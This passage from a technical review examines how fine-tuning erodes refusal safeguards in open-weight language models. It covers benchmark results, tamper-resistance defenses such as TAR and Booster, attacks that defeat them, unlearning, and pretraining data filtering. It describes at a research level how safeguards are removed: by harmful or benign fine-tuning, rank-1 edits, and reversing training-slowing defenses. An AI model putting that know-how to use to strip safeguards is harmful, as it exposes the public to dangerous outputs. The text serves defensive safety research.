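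It is also doubtful how far the curvature argument applies to shielding. In the example, a defense that resets y to zero after every step prevents all the damage. SaLoRA and GuardSpace work roughly this way, because their projections are part of the formula for the weights and apply throughout training. But they calculate the projections only once, so they can't prevent a change in which directions matter. Springer's team recognizes that a projection could work if it followed the sensitive directions as they moved, but didn't test any shielding method. The argument is strongest against a one-time check that the first gradient looks safe.

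The experiments fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven data sets, then rated their answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. These are some of the results for Llama, which scored 1.11 before fine-tuning:

| Training data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 100 math problems | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 random general instructions | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 selected general instructions | 1.18 | 3.70 |
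| Bad medical advice | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful answers | 4.89 | 4.51 |

The paper states that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but LoRA on math left Llama's score nearly unchanged. LoRA on the same data raised Qwen's score from 1.24 to 3.63, so the risk depends heavily on the model.

To predict the damage, the team calculated an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, for each fine-tuned model. With full fine-tuning, the score was higher for most of the damaging data sets than for the harmless ones, though not clearly so for the selected instructions. With LoRA, it didn't track harmfulness. The score grows with the square of the update's size, so a large update in an unremarkable direction can score higher than a small one in a direction that affects safety. Dividing by the squared size would remove this effect.

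The team also found that a few directions dominate F, as the first condition requires. But it estimated F from 100 safe answers, with one gradient per answer, so the estimate can't have a rank above 100, even in the 4,096-dimensional space the team used. Some of the low rank is therefore automatic, as it was for the safety gradient from a single short example.

### Training a model to resist tampering

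Deliberate tampering is a harder problem, because the attacker chooses the method. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues proposed TAR, which simulates harmful fine-tuning during safety training and adjusts the weights so that the safeguard survives it. Later that year, Qi and colleagues showed that modest variations in the attack could defeat such defenses, and warned that evaluations of these defenses easily overstate their durability.

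Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the problem more systematically in *TamperBench*, using nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including five with added defenses. For each combination of attack and model, they searched for the most damaging settings. They counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a knowledge and reasoning test. This rule excludes broken models. Without it, the search found a version of Qwen3-8B that looked harmful but whose score on that test had fallen from 59% to 18%.

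All 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. TAR lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's worst-case score from 0.88 to about 0.76, but even before any attack, the defended model scored only about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the original. Around 8 points of that drop came from answers in the wrong format. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR to three models themselves, it helped one slightly and had no effect on the other two.

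The defenses did better against weak attacks. With short training on data that was only 2% harmful, a tuned version of a defense called Booster cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Under a full-strength attack, models with tuned defenses all still scored 0.82 or higher. Training a model to resist tampering may therefore help with carelessness or slightly contaminated data, even if it doesn't stop a deliberate attacker.

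*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) finds that safeguards built to resist fine-tuning also fail against simpler changes that involve no training, because the harmful knowledge is still in the model. This fits the third premise, because closing one class of routes left another open.

### A defense that rescales singular values

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that multiplies the largest singular values of some matrices by a large factor and adds a layer that cancels the effect. In the 2×2 example from the start, σ₁ could rise from 3 to 3,000 while the next layer shrinks everything along u₁ by a factor of 1,000. The model's outputs stay the same, but the model becomes much harder to train.

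Large singular values slow fine-tuning because they create directions in which the loss curves sharply. Gradient descent becomes unstable if its steps are too large for the most sharply curved direction. If that direction has 10,000 times the curvature of another, 100 steps of a size that suits the first cover only about 1% of the distance to the minimum along the second.

Slowing training can prevent accidental damage, but Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker who knows enough about the defense can restore fast training with effort that grows only linearly with model size. If a developer can rewrite a model without changing what it does, someone else can generally rewrite it again. The result applies to a broad class of defenses that slow training.

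### Knowledge the model never learned

A safeguard might last longer if the model lacks the knowledge needed to answer harmful requests. Refusal is a disposition that applies to many requests at once, so a model that already knows the answers needs only a general shift from declining to answering. Similarly, a willingness to cheat can lead a model to use exploits it already knows. A general shift like this cannot supply missing knowledge, because learning one fact seldom teaches the model others.

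Suppose learning a subject requires 10,000 facts that the model can't infer, each containing 20 bits of information. That makes 200,000 bits, nearly 1,000 times what TinyLoRA's 13 parameters can hold. But a rank-16 adapter on a single 4096 × 4096 matrix has 131,072 parameters, or about 2 million bits at 16 bits each, so an ordinary adapter has room for the facts. The obstacle is obtaining the right material and training on it for long enough.

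Removing knowledge after training has mostly failed to create this obstacle. Rosati's team tested models that had undergone unlearning or related defenses on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The models initially scored 20% to 34%, around the 25% expected from guessing. At one of the learning rates tested, all nine earlier methods failed within 23 to 70 training steps on average, and accuracy rose to between 61% and 64%. Such brief training could hardly teach a subject from scratch, so most of the knowledge was probably still in the weights. A defense's apparent strength can also depend heavily on how it is tested. At the lowest learning rate, the TAR model had reached only 31% after 510 steps.

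Developers can instead filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data without material relevant to biological weapons. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such material, with no measured loss in unrelated abilities. That is far more than a few dozen steps, but the models and training settings differ, so the ratio of the step counts doesn't fairly measure filtering's advantage.

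The figure of 10,000 steps warrants caution because it comes from the group that built the defense. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers of defenses often report resistance to thousands of steps or more, while tests by others support only several hundred. *TamperBench* doesn't cover filtering. The filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, for example from a search tool. A more capable model may be able to work out some of what the filter removed.

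Filtering also fails to prevent behaviors that don't depend on rare knowledge. Ordinary text contains plenty of material for flattery, cheating on a test and adopting a malicious persona, as well as for many tasks a model should refuse, such as writing a threatening message.

### Who controls the training

Small edits can easily remove or restore refusal. Whoever holds the weights can restore it with a rank-1 change or a single safe example, but this doesn't stop someone who wants the safeguard gone. Whether easy repair is useful therefore depends on who controls the model.

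A company that offers fine-tuning as a service keeps the weights, so it can choose the training method, add a shield such as GuardSpace, test and repair the result, and refuse to serve a model that fails. Customers control only the data. But in Springer and colleagues' experiments, 100 selected instructions with no harmful content damaged Llama under full fine-tuning about as much as bad medical advice did. A filter on the training data would probably let them through, so the provider has to test the trained model as well.

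With an open-weight model, anyone can skip the shield and the repair, and the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The failure of tamper-resistant training matters most here because only protections built in before release remain. Shielding and repair still work as well for an honest user who fine-tunes an open model as they do for a company, but the main obstacle left for a dishonest user is whatever information is missing from the model.
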